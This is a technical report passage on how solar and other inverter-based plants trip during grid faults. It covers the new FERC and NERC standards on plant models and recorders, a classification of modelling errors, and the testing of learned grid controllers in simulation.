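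The installer selects which edition of the standard, and which regional options within it, a rooftop inverter follows. Most evidence of wrong settings comes from systems installed under the 2015 edition. In preliminary results from a federal inspection programme, 37% of 794 inverters had the wrong settings for the functions that adjust power to the local voltage. Inspectors could not tell whether someone had changed the settings after installation. These functions are separate from ride-through, so the figure does not measure how many inverters would trip in a fault.

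In the field, 30% to 50% of the sampled 2015-edition systems did not reduce their power as required when the grid's frequency rose too high, although most inverters did so in the laboratory. AEMO accounted for this in its model by multiplying the required response by 35% instead of assuming full compliance. After a disconnection, 15% to 40% of systems returned to full power faster than the standard allowed.

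South Australia had already required new inverters to pass a ride-through test from August 2020. But AEMO saw no improvement in how they rode through two faults in early 2021, and modelled them with the same trip parameters as other inverters built to the 2015 edition of the standard.

Newer systems did better in the South Australian faults of March 2024, when inverters below 30 kW installed after April 2023 hardly tripped. That date is more than a year after the 2020 edition became mandatory, which suggests that many systems installed in between did not behave as it required. Wrong settings would explain the delay, since correctly set inverters passed the laboratory tests, but AEMO's validation report does not give a cause.

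Larger systems, of 30 to 100 kW, showed no such improvement and lost about 40% of their output whatever their installation date. AEMO had noticed in 2021 that these systems disconnected more often than small ones. *Maximising Solar ROI*, from the Australian research centre RACE for 2030, attributes a disproportionate share of the risk to commercial systems above 30 kVA. Information about their protection settings still varies between brands and networks.

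### What the results change in operation

A fault that trips a power station can now trip rooftop solar as well, and the grid must have enough reserve to replace both. AEMO uses the models to reassess how much power the lines may carry, how much fast reserve it needs and how much inertia (the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines) must stay online. If the combined loss is too large in a study, AEMO can buy more reserve or tighten network limits.

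In its June 2025 validation report, AEMO asked the transmission companies to review the limits they recommend and to allow for errors of 30% in either direction. Suppose a fault would disconnect a 250 MW generating unit, and the model predicts a further net loss of 200 MW. With a 30% error, that further loss could be from 140 to 260 MW, so a cautious operator would prepare to lose 510 MW in total.

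The report also identified a brief danger that does not show up in the final loss. After a fault, customer demand recovers slightly sooner than solar output, so the rest of the grid has to supply the difference for about 200 milliseconds. Recordings from two Adelaide feeders show this swing, and the models reproduce it closely. In simulations of South Australia with a more severe fault and more rooftop solar, the swing could exceed 1,000 MW.

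Improved inverters will reduce these risks only as they replace older ones. In early 2024, the 2020 edition of the standard covered 12% of small solar capacity in Victoria and 11% in South Australia, and AEMO expected the cost of retrofitting the rest to be prohibitive. CSIRO reports that household batteries and electric vehicles responded to disturbances very differently from solar inverters in laboratory tests, so models will need separate parameters for them.

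## FERC Order 901 and the mandatory standards on models and monitoring

Most of what NERC asked of solar, wind and battery owners after Blue Cut was voluntary. On 19 October 2023, FERC issued Order No. 901, which directed NERC to write mandatory standards for these plants. In *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), FERC explained that it had approved the first reliability standards in 2007, when nearly all generation came from synchronous machines, and that they contained no performance requirements specific to inverter-based resources. Planners therefore lacked the tools to connect these plants reliably. FERC cited a long run of NERC reports and alerts, and said that industry had known of the problem since at least 2016.

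### What FERC ordered

The order covers data sharing, model validation, studies and plant performance. Plant owners, transmission owners and distribution companies must give planners and operators the data they need to predict how IBRs will behave. Models must be comprehensive, validated and promptly updated. Planners and operators must use validated models in their studies and examine effects both within and between their areas. Plants must support voltage and frequency, restore output at a suitable rate after a disturbance and keep their PLLs synchronised.

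FERC staggered the work over three years. The prefixes in the table stand for protection and control (PRC), modelling (MOD), interconnection reliability operations (IRO), transmission operations (TOP), transmission planning (TPL) and facilities (FAC).

| Deadline for filing with FERC | Subject | Standards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2024 | Recorders, ride-through, analysis of unexpected losses | PRC-028-1, PRC-029-1, PRC-030-1 | All approved by July 2025 |
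| 4 November 2025 | Data sharing, verification and validation | MOD-026-2, MOD-032-2, MOD-033-3, IRO-010-6, TOP-003-8 | Approved on 19 February 2026 |
| 4 November 2026 | Planning and operational studies | TPL-001-6, FAC-011-5, TOP-003-9 | Ballots passed, NERC board vote due in October 2026 |

FERC let NERC set the effective dates through its own process, but it worried that known problems could stay unresolved indefinitely without a time limit. It wanted every standard in force well before 2030.

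### Registration of smaller plants

Reliability standards bind only the companies on NERC's register. For years the register left out solar plants below 75 MVA. In 2022, FERC ordered NERC to close this gap. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's article *NERC Advances Inverter-Based Resource Registration With FERC Petition* (2025), FERC approved new registration criteria in June 2024. In August 2025, NERC asked to change its definitions of generator owner and operator to match.

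The new category covers plants of at least 20 MVA that connect at 60 kV or more. Several small plants count together if they feed a common connection point through a system built mainly to deliver their power. Three 8 MVA solar farms that share a line to a 69 kV substation would all qualify, because their combined capacity is 24 MVA. In its February 2026 order, FERC used an estimate of 491 owners in this category, in addition to the 1,343 generator owners of all kinds already registered.

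Standards began to apply to the newly covered non-BES IBRs on 15 May 2026. *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, from the law firm Steptoe, lists rules on voltage control and on supplying data to operators among the first to apply. The new PRC standards follow on their own timetables.

Rooftop systems and other small plants are not on the register. Order 901 instead requires transmission owners and distribution companies to supply data and models for them. FERC also told NERC to require the use of DER_A, the aggregate model that AEMO adapted for Australian rooftop systems.

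### Recorders, ride-through and unexpected losses

PRC-028-1 requires owners to install equipment that records disturbances. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation by a Texas RE executive, mentions three kinds of recorder. Sequence-of-events recorders log when breakers and protective functions operate, fault recorders capture the waveform at high speed for a short time, and dynamic disturbance recorders follow slower changes over a longer period. Order 901 also requires owners to share the recordings with planners and operators, which should make playback possible at many more plants.

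PRC-029-1 now covers ride-through for solar plants, batteries and newer wind turbines. The older PRC-024, whose table manufacturers misread before Blue Cut, continues as PRC-024-4, which FERC (2025) describes as covering only synchronous machines and the two oldest types of wind turbine.

Coyne divides the duties in PRC-029-1 into design and operation. For design, an owner must show that the plant can ride through disturbances inside the boundary, with evidence such as dynamic simulations, studies, and an evaluation of the plant's protection and control settings. For operation, the owner must put the settings into the equipment and keep recordings showing that the plant rode through disturbances.

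PRC-030-1, *Unexpected Inverter-Based Resource Event Mitigation*, makes a plant's owner responsible for analysing a loss of output that should not have happened and dealing with the cause. The owners of the plants near Odessa had no such duty under the old rules.

The table gives owners' compliance deadlines, taken from Coyne's August 2026 presentation. The recorder deadlines apply to plants that entered service by 1 April 2025, or by 15 May 2026 in the newly registered group. Plants commissioned after 1 July 2026 need recorders from their first day of commercial operation.

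| Standard | The owner's main duty | Larger plants, already registered | Newly registered plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-028-1 | Install recorders | Half by the end of 2028, all by 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2030 |
| PRC-029-1, design | Show that the design can ride through | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| PRC-029-1, operation | Ride through real disturbances | When PRC-028-1 recorders are due | When PRC-028-1 recorders are due |
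| PRC-030-1 | Analyse unexpected losses | 1 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| MOD-032-2 | Supply data for planners' shared models | 1 April 2029 | 1 April 2029 |
| MOD-026-2 | Supply verified and validated models | 1 April 2029 or later | 1 April 2029 |

The order of these dates weakens the standards for several years. From October 2026, the owner of an older plant must explain an unexpected loss, but might not have a recorder until 2030. The owner must also show that the design complies, and can use simulations to do so, more than two years before MOD-026-2 requires verified models. The duty to perform in a real fault starts only once recorders are in place. This is fair to owners, who can't prove performance without measurements, but for some plants the duty will start more than thirteen years after Blue Cut.

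### Data and plant models

MOD-032-2 governs the data behind planners' shared models. Planning coordinators, who oversee planning across a region, write the data requirements with their transmission planners, and owners must meet them. A planner that accepts user-defined models must share its requirements for them with other planners in the same interconnection on request. IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8, which take effect in April 2029, govern the data used to run the grid. They add IBR data to what operators must request and require models submitted for operations to be consistent with the planning model, except for changes that operations need. This should prevent owners from giving planners and operators unrelated models of the same plant.

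MOD-026-2, which replaces two older standards, is the central standard for individual plants. It is meant to ensure that models "represent the in-service equipment". By 1 April 2027, planning coordinators and transmission planners must jointly write requirements for dynamic models. Plant owners then submit phasor and EMT models with documentation, and the transmission planner reviews them. For a plant commissioned before 1 April 2026, the owner must submit an EMT model only if the transmission planner has identified the plant as needing one.

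Most of these duties start in April 2029, but Coyne explains that an owner who already sent a verified model under the old standards can wait until ten years after that submission to send a new one. If the owner sent a model in 2024, the next one would be due in 2034, and the EMT model follows the same cycle. The standards will formally be in force before 2030, as FERC wanted, but some plants' models could remain unexamined under them well into the 2030s.

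MOD-033-3 covers the models of whole regions. At least every 24 months, each planning coordinator must compare its model with the real grid's behavior, both for steady power flows and for a local dynamic event. Reliability coordinators and transmission operators must supply the measurements. Order 901 had asked for more, directing NERC to require planners to validate models of registered IBRs with recordings from the plants' own equipment. NERC presented MOD-033-3 as one of its answers to that directive. A regional comparison can include those recordings, but it does not show which plant's model is wrong, and a mild event would not test any plant's trip settings.

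### The standards on planning and operational studies

The last group of standards must reach FERC by 4 November 2026. In February, ERCOT's *IBRWG NERC Updates* (2026) listed thirteen existing standards that the two drafting projects might change, including MOD-026, PRC-028 and PRC-029. Only two of the thirteen, TPL-001 and FAC-011, went to ballot, along with TOP-003, which was not listed. TPL-001-6 covers planning studies, while FAC-011-5 and TOP-003-9 cover operations. TOP-003-9 already revises TOP-003-8, which does not take effect until 2029.

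TPL-001-6 passed its ballot in spring 2026 with 82.6%, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 310* (2026). Support in the final ballot was 87.5%, according to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026) of 27 August. FAC-011-5 received 98.3% and TOP-003-9 received 89.1%, enough to skip a final ballot. At that point NERC planned to put all three to its board in October and then file them with FERC, so FERC could not yet approve or reject them. NERC was still working on a separate EMT modelling project, which it expected to finish in September or October.

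FERC's instructions on studies address one weakness that the Odessa faults exposed, which is that a local study would miss distant plants. Studies that cross boundaries should include those plants. But the studies will be unreliable if their models are inaccurate, and owners do not have to supply verified models before April 2029.

### Blue Cut and Odessa under the new rules

A design review would probably have missed the cause of the false frequency trips at Blue Cut. An engineer would have found nothing wrong with the 57 Hz trip setting, because the old table allowed an instant trip at that frequency. The flaw was in how the inverters measured frequency, which a list of settings would not show. The rules would have exposed it after the first fault, because a recorder would have shown the grid close to 60 Hz while the plant shut down, and PRC-030 would have required the owner to find out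 why.

Momentary cessation is easier to catch in advance because it is a setting that an owner or manufacturer can look up. NERC's new definition of ride-through, which FERC approved together with PRC-029-1, requires a plant to continue operating as well as stay connected. This makes it hard to keep claiming that an inverter supplying no current is riding through. But the new definition would not have fixed every plant, because some of the inverters installed at the time could not stop using momentary cessation without major modification. Owners of such equipment could now apply for a hardware-limitation exemption under PRC-029-1 until 1 October 2027.

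An exemption still helps planners. According to i2X FIRST's *January 27 2026 Meeting Recap* (2026), the notes of a forum on these standards, the owner sends the details of the limitation to the regional enforcement body, the planning coordinator, the transmission planner, the transmission operator and the reliability coordinator. Planners can then include in their models which plants cannot ride through a disturbance, which nobody could do before Blue Cut.

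For the trips at Odessa, the main gain is that compliance with PRC-029 depends on whether a plant trips, whichever protective function causes it. Under the new definition, Plant B would have failed in both 2021 and 2022, although a different function tripped it each time. But an owner who repaired the first function would learn of the second only from a test, a complete model or another fault.

Plant M, whose inverters had low-voltage ride-through switched off, is a harder case. An owner could meet the design requirement in PRC-029 with a simulation that had ride-through switched on, and the requirement on field settings would not apply until the plant had its recorders. Verification under MOD-026-2 might have exposed the error, but only if the documents used showed the actual settings of the inverters on site.

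Models can still have the omissions found in the Odessa models. MOD-032-2 lets owners submit standard library models, user-defined models or both for the shared regional case, so a regional study can still include plant models that cannot represent most of the causes of tripping seen in the field. EMT models can represent nearly every kind of trip, and verification under MOD-026-2 covers a model's structure as well as its parameter values. A reviewer with a full list of the plant's protective functions should therefore notice if the model omits one, but without that list the reviewer has little to compare a closed model with.

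It is also unclear how closely a model must match the measurements. NERC's definition of validation sets no limit, and FERC's description of the five standards approved in February includes no general numerical threshold. If one is set, it will most likely be in the joint requirements due in April 2027, and the same model could then pass in one region and fail in another. Planners who set a limit will also need to specify the time window for measuring error, because including samples from ordinary operation makes the error look smaller, as the playback example showed.

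### Objections on cost, old equipment and timing

Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, supported MOD-026-2 but asked FERC to remove the exclusion for older plants whose manufacturers no longer support EMT models. They argued that the exclusion shifted the work to transmission planners, who have neither access to the plants nor knowledge of the equipment. They also feared that manufacturers would have less reason to maintain models over a plant's life.

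NERC replied that owners without the manufacturer's help would have to build a model by deliberately stressing the plant, which was expensive and could endanger the grid. It said planners could instead use a generic EMT model with parameters from similar plants. FERC accepted this in its February order and kept the exclusion, though an owner must document that the manufacturer's support has ended. FERC added that if the transmission provider carries out an EMT study, a new plant must still supply a validated EMT model to connect.

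The Odessa figures suggest that the exclusion would affect a small share of losses. One of the three manufacturers involved had stopped making large inverters, and plants that appear to have used its equipment lost 107 MW in 2022, about 6% of the total. Some of those plants may still have had working EMT models. The grid operators' argument about incentives is harder to dismiss, because the share could grow if more manufacturers withdraw support. Borrowed parameters are a weak substitute, since inverters of the same type can run different firmware and settings.

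PRC-029-1 drew more criticism. Industry groups questioned its development, its differences from IEEE 2800 and its effect on competition. In its *Ride-through NOPR Reply Comments*, NERC defended the process as fair and open and said it had never intended to align the two standards fully, because they have different purposes. An inverter designed to meet IEEE 2800 may therefore need separate evidence that it meets PRC-029-1.

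Two objections led to changes. The first concerned plants that connect through high-voltage direct current (HVDC) cables, such as distant offshore wind farms, some of which could not meet the full requirement without risking heat damage, as FERC (2025) reports. When the voltage on land falls to $V$ per unit, the converter there can export at most about $V$ times its rated power $P$. If the wind farm keeps generating at full output, a chopper must burn off the rest in a resistor. Over $t$ seconds it absorbs

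$E = (1 - V)\,P\,t$

For a 1,000 MW wind farm and a dip to 0.5 pu lasting two seconds, this is 1,000 megajoules. Longer or deeper dips need a larger resistor, which engineers cannot easily add to a finished link.

The other objection was that the exemption in PRC-029-1 applies only to plants in service by its effective date. Developers often order equipment years before a project is finished, so a plant whose hardware was chosen before the standard existed could still miss the exemption. FERC approved PRC-029-1 in July 2025 but gave NERC 12 months to deal with both objections, and also told it to address older plants whose documents are missing. RTO Insider reports that FERC later refused a request from two clean energy associations to encourage NERC to finish quickly.

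NERC responded with PRC-029-2, which revises the exemption for hardware limitations, according to the consultancy TRC. The revision passed a ballot in July 2026 with 88.1% support according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026), or 90.8% according to Texas RE. NYSRC voted against it. NERC had until 28 August to file the revision and wanted it to take effect on 1 October. On 27 August, Texas RE still listed PRC-029-1 as the version due to take effect on 1 October.

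Complaints about cost are more common than estimates of it. FERC estimated that annual review and record-keeping under MOD-032-2 would take each generator owner eight hours and cost about $508. The estimate excludes recorders, new models and engineering studies. It also seems low compared with the time owners reported spending on NERC's 2024 survey.

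## Parameter error, simplified structure and missing logic across the cases

A model can get a protective trip wrong in the quantity it measures, in its threshold, or by leaving the trip out. Let $x$ be the disturbance together with the plant's condition when it happens, $p$ the plant's settings, and $f$ the equations for its output while it is connected. The plant's real output is

$y = s(x)\,f(x, p), \qquad s(x) = 1 \ \text{if} \ m(x) \le c, \ \text{otherwise} \ 0$

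where $m(x)$ is the quantity that the protection measures, such as the size of a voltage angle jump, and $c$ is the trip threshold.

A model with a parameter error computes $f(x, \hat{p})$, where the equations are right but the value $\hat{p}$ is wrong. A trip modeled with the wrong threshold is also a parameter error.

A structural simplification replaces $f$ with a simpler function $g(x, p)$, and no choice of $p$ makes $g$ equal to $f$ for every $x$. Simplifying $m$ has the same effect on the trip.

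With missing logic, the model computes $f(x, p)$ and omits $s$. Its error is

$\hat{y} - y = \left(1 - s(x)\right) f(x, p)$

Suppose a 100 MW plant at full output trips on any angle jump above 15 degrees, and its model is exact except that it omits this trip. The model's error is zero for a 14-degree jump and 100 MW for a 16-degree jump.

### Fitting a wrong equation to data

Statisticians have studied wrong equations for decades. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), separated uncertainty about a model's parameters from the inadequacy of the model itself. They wrote each measurement $z$ as

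$z = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$

where $\eta$ is the computer model, $\theta$ its parameters, $\varepsilon$ the measurement noise and $\delta$ the model discrepancy. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning model discrepancy*, define discrepancy as the mismatch that remains even when the true parameters are known. Simplified structure and missing logic both belong in $\delta$, and parameter error does not.

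O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, shows what happens when an engineer ignores $\delta$. He imagines a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. At low effort it converts 65%, but friction takes a growing share as effort increases, so the true output is $0.65x/(1 + 0.05x)$. The engineer's model leaves out friction and assumes the output is $\beta x$. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of $\beta$ is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements it is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and with unlimited data it settles at 0.565. Going from 11 to 91 measurements hardly changes the estimate but shrinks its standard deviation, so the true value of 0.65 goes from three standard deviations away to almost seven. At an effort of 6, outside the measured range, the model fitted to unlimited data predicts 3.39 units of work, but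 the machine delivers 3.0.

If the equation had been right, the extra measurements would have brought the estimate closer to 0.65. This is why more data often reduces parameter error, provided the recordings include disturbances in which the parameter matters.

Including $\delta$ helps only partly. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve fitted to the data. According to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), the choice of process reflects beliefs about how smooth the discrepancy is. In O'Hagan's example, the corrected model predicts well inside the measured range and improves with more data. Outside that range, nothing is known about $\delta$, and the prediction reverts to that of the uncorrected model. The parameter $\theta$ also stays uncertain, because for any value of it, some $\delta$ makes the sum of model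 and discrepancy match reality exactly. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, found that the method predicts a system's response more reliably than it estimates parameters.

A smooth correction works well for many structural simplifications, because leaving out friction or a fast control loop usually causes an error that changes gradually with $x$, but it works poorly for a missing trip. If every recording of the 100 MW plant had an angle jump below 15 degrees, the measured discrepancy would be zero, and so would the fitted correction, with little uncertainty around it. At 16 degrees the corrected model would still be wrong by 100 MW.

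### Why varying the parameters does not reveal a missing trip

Engineers can account for an unknown parameter by simulating a range of values. If a plant's recovery rate is between 20% and 100% of output per second, simulations at those two rates show it recovering from zero in five seconds and one second, respectively. The real recovery time should fall between the two unless the plant trips.

*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Internal discrepancy is the part of a model's error that modellers can measure by experimenting on the simulator, for example by varying parameters they normally hold fixed, adding random noise at each step or solving the equations more finely. The spread of the results indicates how much the simplifications matter. External discrepancy, which includes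 processes that the modellers left out or did not know about, does not show up in these experiments. They can therefore give a narrow range of outcomes for a plant whose real response lies far outside it.

If a fraction $q$ of disturbances crosses a plant's trip threshold, the chance that none of $n$ recordings includes a trip is $(1 - q)^n$. With $q$ at 5% and ten recordings, that chance is 60%.

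In *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan propose better prior knowledge of the discrepancy as the remedy. In the machine example, it helps to know that friction is negligible at low effort and grows as effort increases. For an inverter, the equivalent knowledge is the manufacturer's full list of protective functions and how each one measures its input.

A parameter error can have the same effect as missing logic. A model with its phase-jump trip threshold set to 90 degrees behaves like a model without the trip in every disturbance the plant is likely to meet. The wrong threshold is still much easier to find than a missing trip, because an engineer can compare the parameter with the installed setting.

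### The cases compared

The table sorts the main cases by kind of error and gives the check most likely to have found the error in advance. "None found" means that investigators reported no error of that kind, though there may have been one.

| Case | Parameter error | Simplified structure | Missing logic | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western blackout, 1996 | None found | Customer demand, dc line controls | Automatic controls at several plants | Playback on a model of the whole region |
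| Blue Cut, false frequency readings | None: 57 Hz was the installed setting | No PLL or measurement window | Trip on the inverter's own reading | Hardware test with recorded waveforms |
| Blue Cut, momentary cessation | Threshold and recovery rate | No plant controller ramp | The pause itself, in many models | Document review |
| Canyon 2, overvoltage trips | None found | No voltage spikes in phasor models | Instantaneous trip | Hardware test |
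| Odessa, PLL and phase-jump trips | None found | No PLL in phasor models | Both trips | Hardware test |
| Odessa, dc bus unbalance | None found | No dc side | Unbalance trip | Hardware test |
| Odessa, Plant M in 2022 | Ride-through off at the plant, probably on in the model | None found | None found | Document review using as-left settings |
| NERC's 2024 survey | Voltage thresholds, droop gains, deadbands | Not examined | Not examined | Document review |
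| West Murray, 2019 | None found in the plant models | Studies without the neighbouring farms | None found | EMT study of all the farms |
| West Murray, 2020 and 2021 | None found in the plant models | Studies without the neighbouring farms | None found | EMT study in weak sunlight |
| Rooftop solar in Australia | Voltage at which all inverters stop | One model for thousands of inverters | Phase-jump trips | Hardware test |
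| Gas plant in south Texas, 2022 | Voltage regulator settings | Unknown | Unknown | Commissioning test after the upgrade |
| Iberian blackout, first trips | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None without recordings |

Document review works best for parameter errors. It can easily overlook missing logic, because a reviewer who works through the model's parameters won't come across a function the model leaves out. NERC's survey worked this way, so it measured how often parameter values disagreed but did not estimate how often trips were missing from the models.

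A hardware test can reveal logic that a document review misses, because the real inverter contains that logic whether or not anyone has documented it. It would still have missed the wrong setting at Plant M. Playback can expose any of the three kinds of problem if the disturbance is severe enough, but it seldom identifies which one. An EMT study can show only the effects of what the modeller included.

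### Where the kinds mix

The false frequency readings at Blue Cut involved two kinds of modeling error, and planners would have had to fix both to reproduce the trips. Adding only a 57 Hz trip would have had no effect, because the simulated frequency would have stayed near 60 Hz. If planners had added only a PLL, its reading would have dipped without affecting the plant. In the terms of the first equation, the model needed both $s$ and an accurate $m$. Modeling the dc bus unbalance trip at Odessa also required both.

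Updated findings on the 2022 Odessa fault show how uncertain the sorting into these three categories can be. ERCOT first attributed the 131 MW lost at Plant K/L to momentary cessation. *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update* (Gravois, 2022), a presentation by an ERCOT engineer that November, reports that the plant's ride-through mode, including momentary cessation, was off at the time. The inverters had cut their output because of a loss of auxiliary power, a phase jump above 20 degrees or both. A parameter sets whether the ride-through mode is on, but a library model has no logic for the response to a phase jump. If the phase jump or the loss of auxiliary power caused the cut, correct parameters could have explained only about 9% of the solar loss instead of 16%, all of it at Plant M.

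The evidence from two other plants is too poor to classify their model failures as parameter error, simplified structure or missing logic. At Plant N/O, 38 of 166 inverters logged a trip on high grid frequency, but the table that matches fault codes to causes was wrong, so the real cause is unknown. At Plant F, 25 of 26 inverters went into standby, and commands from the plant controller had overwritten their logs.

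Repairing a plant can also replace one kind of model error with another. By the end of September 2022, the owner of Plant B had disabled the phase-jump trip, raised the overvoltage thresholds and halved the K-factor. In mid-November the owner was still preparing a new model. Until it arrived, planners presumably had the old one, in which the missing phase-jump trip no longer mattered but the K-factor was now wrong. At the plants with dc bus unbalance, the manufacturer updated the software that regulates the dc bus, and Gravois noted that the owners need not submit new models because the old ones had no dc side. The same model therefore represented the inverters before and after the update.

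### West Murray and the synchronous plants

Of all the cases, the West Murray oscillations fit least well under parameter error, simplified structure or missing logic. The manufacturers' EMT models were adequate ($f$ in the equation), but engineers had not simulated the conditions that mattered ($x$), which were several farms running together and, later, several in weak sunlight.

Oscillations also give more warning than trips do. As the grid weakens or developers add inverters, the inverters increasingly magnify voltage disturbances, so a scan of the system can show that it is approaching instability. But a plant that trips at an angle jump of 15 degrees looks the same at 14 degrees as one that never trips. This difference is probably another reason detailed models succeeded in West Murray and failed in Texas.

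Synchronous plants have had the same kinds of error. Protection malfunctioned at the McNary hydroelectric plant in 1996, and a gas plant more than 450 miles from the Odessa fault lost 309 MW in June 2022. The NERC webinar on the Odessa disturbance attributes this loss to incorrect settings from a 2020 upgrade of the excitation system, which supplies the rotor's magnetising current. The gas plant's control system had also given its operator wrong information, and staff corrected the problem by putting the automatic voltage regulator in automatic mode. The fourteen solar plants together lost five times as much power as the gas plant.

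### Errors that several plants share

In a study of a whole region, some of the errors in individual models average out. If a region has ten 100 MW plants and each model is wrong by about 5 MW, independently and in either direction, the error in the total is about $5\sqrt{10}$, or 16 MW. That is 1.6% of the region's output, compared with 5% for each plant.

Missing trips do not cancel in this way, because a model without a trip can only overstate how much output survives. If each plant has a 10% chance of an unpredicted trip in a given fault, the expected loss is 100 MW, however the trips are related. The chance of a very large loss depends on whether the plants fail independently. If they do, the probability that five or more trip together is

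$\sum_{k=5}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.0016$

If all ten have the same inverter with the same flaw, they trip together with probability 0.1, which is about 60 times as likely, and the whole 1,000 MW is lost. Real fleets lie between these extremes. For $n$ plants with a trip probability of $q$ each and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the variance of the number that trip is

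$nq(1 - q)\left[1 + (n - 1)\rho\right]$

For the ten plants, the standard deviation of the loss is 95 MW at $\rho = 0$, 222 MW at $\rho = 0.5$ and 300 MW at $\rho = 1$.

The correlation appears to be well above zero at Odessa, since plants with one manufacturer's inverters accounted for most of the solar loss in 2022. Those plants had no single shared flaw, but their phase-jump trips had a common origin. Gravois explains that the manufacturer needed anti-islanding protection to certify its inverters under UL 1741, a US product standard, although neither the transmission grid nor the inverters required it. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold from 15 to 35 degrees or disabling the function, and owners had to request the change. ERCOT lists only the plants that lost output, not how many similar plants rode through, and nobody can estimate $\rho$ without that number.

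Repairs can spread in the same way. The manufacturer whose inverters tripped on dc unbalance planned to update all its inverters in ERCOT's area, with one exception. ERCOT also planned to contact plants that had the same equipment as the affected plants but had not been involved in either Odessa event.

Plants with inverters from different makers can also share an error. Owners who copied the PRC-024 boundary gave inverters of several brands similar limits, so those inverters could trip in the same fault. A planner can test the effect of a shared flaw by disconnecting every plant with the same inverter type, or the same copied setting, in a single simulation. This requires a record of each plant's inverter types and settings.

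## What the record implies for learned controllers tested in simulation

Researchers have begun to train grid controllers in the same kinds of simulation that failed to predict the trips at Blue Cut and Odessa. A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a simulator, and a training program gives each result a reward and adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. Training takes thousands of attempts, many of them bad, so nobody would do it from scratch on a live grid.

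A policy may then earn a different reward on the real grid from the one it earned in the simulator. If $J_{sim}(\pi)$ and $J_{real}(\pi)$ are the average rewards of a policy $\pi$ in each, the gap between simulation and reality is

$G(\pi) = J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)$

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) also treats the gap as a property of the policy. It traces the gap to differences between simulation and reality in what the policy measures, what its actions do, and timing, since most simulators assume an action takes effect at once. The same simulator can therefore be good enough for one controller and misleading for another.

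### Controllers for fast grid actions

An early proposed use of learned controllers was emergency load shedding, which disconnects some customers after a fault so that the voltage can recover. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, trained a controller for this on a test network with 39 buses, or connection points. They noted that learned control usually cannot guarantee the system's safety, and designed their method to reduce that problem. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, used a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. Across 56,000 scenarios, their method reduced load shedding by 26% on average and outperformed existing rule-based control in 99.7% of cases.

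That leaves about 170 scenarios in which it did not. The grid is synthetic, so no recordings of real faults on it exist to compare with the simulation. A policy that disconnects fewer customers may leave less margin for solar plants that trip unexpectedly, so the 26% saving would carry over to the real Texas grid only if the simulated plants respond to faults as real ones do.

Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used a much more detailed simulator in *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions*. They studied a 2009 event in southern Texas, where a 345 kV line tripped and left a wind plant connected through a single line with series capacitors. The controls of the plant's type 3 turbines and the capacitors began to oscillate together. The researchers rebuilt the network in PSCAD, an EMT program, and trained a policy that reads 0.4 seconds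 of the plant's power output and sets the gain of the plant's outer control loops. In the test, oscillations began at one second, and switching on the policy at five seconds greatly reduced them.

The test took place entirely in simulation, although the paper calls it a real-world event setting. In 2009 the line trip set off the oscillation, whereas in the simulation the line was already out and the researchers started the oscillation by raising control gains, including the ones that the policy adjusts. The test therefore shows that the policy can correct a mistuned gain that it controls. To save computing time, the researchers also used one representative simulation for all gains within a preset range. That is reasonable for an oscillation that changes gradually with the gain, but it could miss a trip at another gain in the range.

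Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, trained a policy to support grid frequency with a battery. Their training simulator reduces the grid to one equation, in which the frequency deviation $\Delta f$ changes with the balance of power:

$\Delta f_{t+1} = \Delta f_t + \dfrac{\Delta t}{2H}\left(\Delta P_t - D\,\Delta f_t - P_{ESS}\right)$

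Here $H$ is the grid's inertia, $D$ its damping, $\Delta P_t$ the power imbalance and $P_{ESS}$ the battery's output. The equation represents the inverter only by $P_{ESS}$. To keep the inverter from oscillating against the grid, the team scanned a separate converter model and used 18,081 labelled samples to train neural networks that classify operating points as stable or unstable. If the policy outputs an unstable point, a correction step replaces it with a nearby stable one. In the simulation, the largest frequency deviation was 0.73 Hz without the battery, 0.40 Hz with an uncorrected policy and 0.44 Hz with the correction.

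Liu and colleagues claim 100% stability without violations, meaning that every action was inside the region their network labelled stable. The network classified 99.64% of the validation points correctly. They also tested four pairs of operating points on a laboratory converter connected to a grid simulator, where correcting the points replaced distorted, oscillating currents with steady ones. This is good evidence for those points, but the tests included no faults. The team calculated the stable region for only one value of grid impedance, and the impedance would change if a line tripped.

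Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, trained a policy to replace an inverter's voltage control, using averaged equations for its output filter. They then compressed the network from 13,442 parameters to as few as 487, so that it ran in about 1.2 microseconds per control cycle. In a simulation with the filter's inductance 20% above nominal and its capacitance 20% below, the voltage overshot by 1.33% after a sudden change in load, compared with 2.50% for a conventional controller. On kilowatt-scale hardware, the compressed policies produced less current distortion than the conventional controller but at least twice its steady-state error. The inverter was supplying a load by itself, so the study did not test how the policy would respond to a grid fault.

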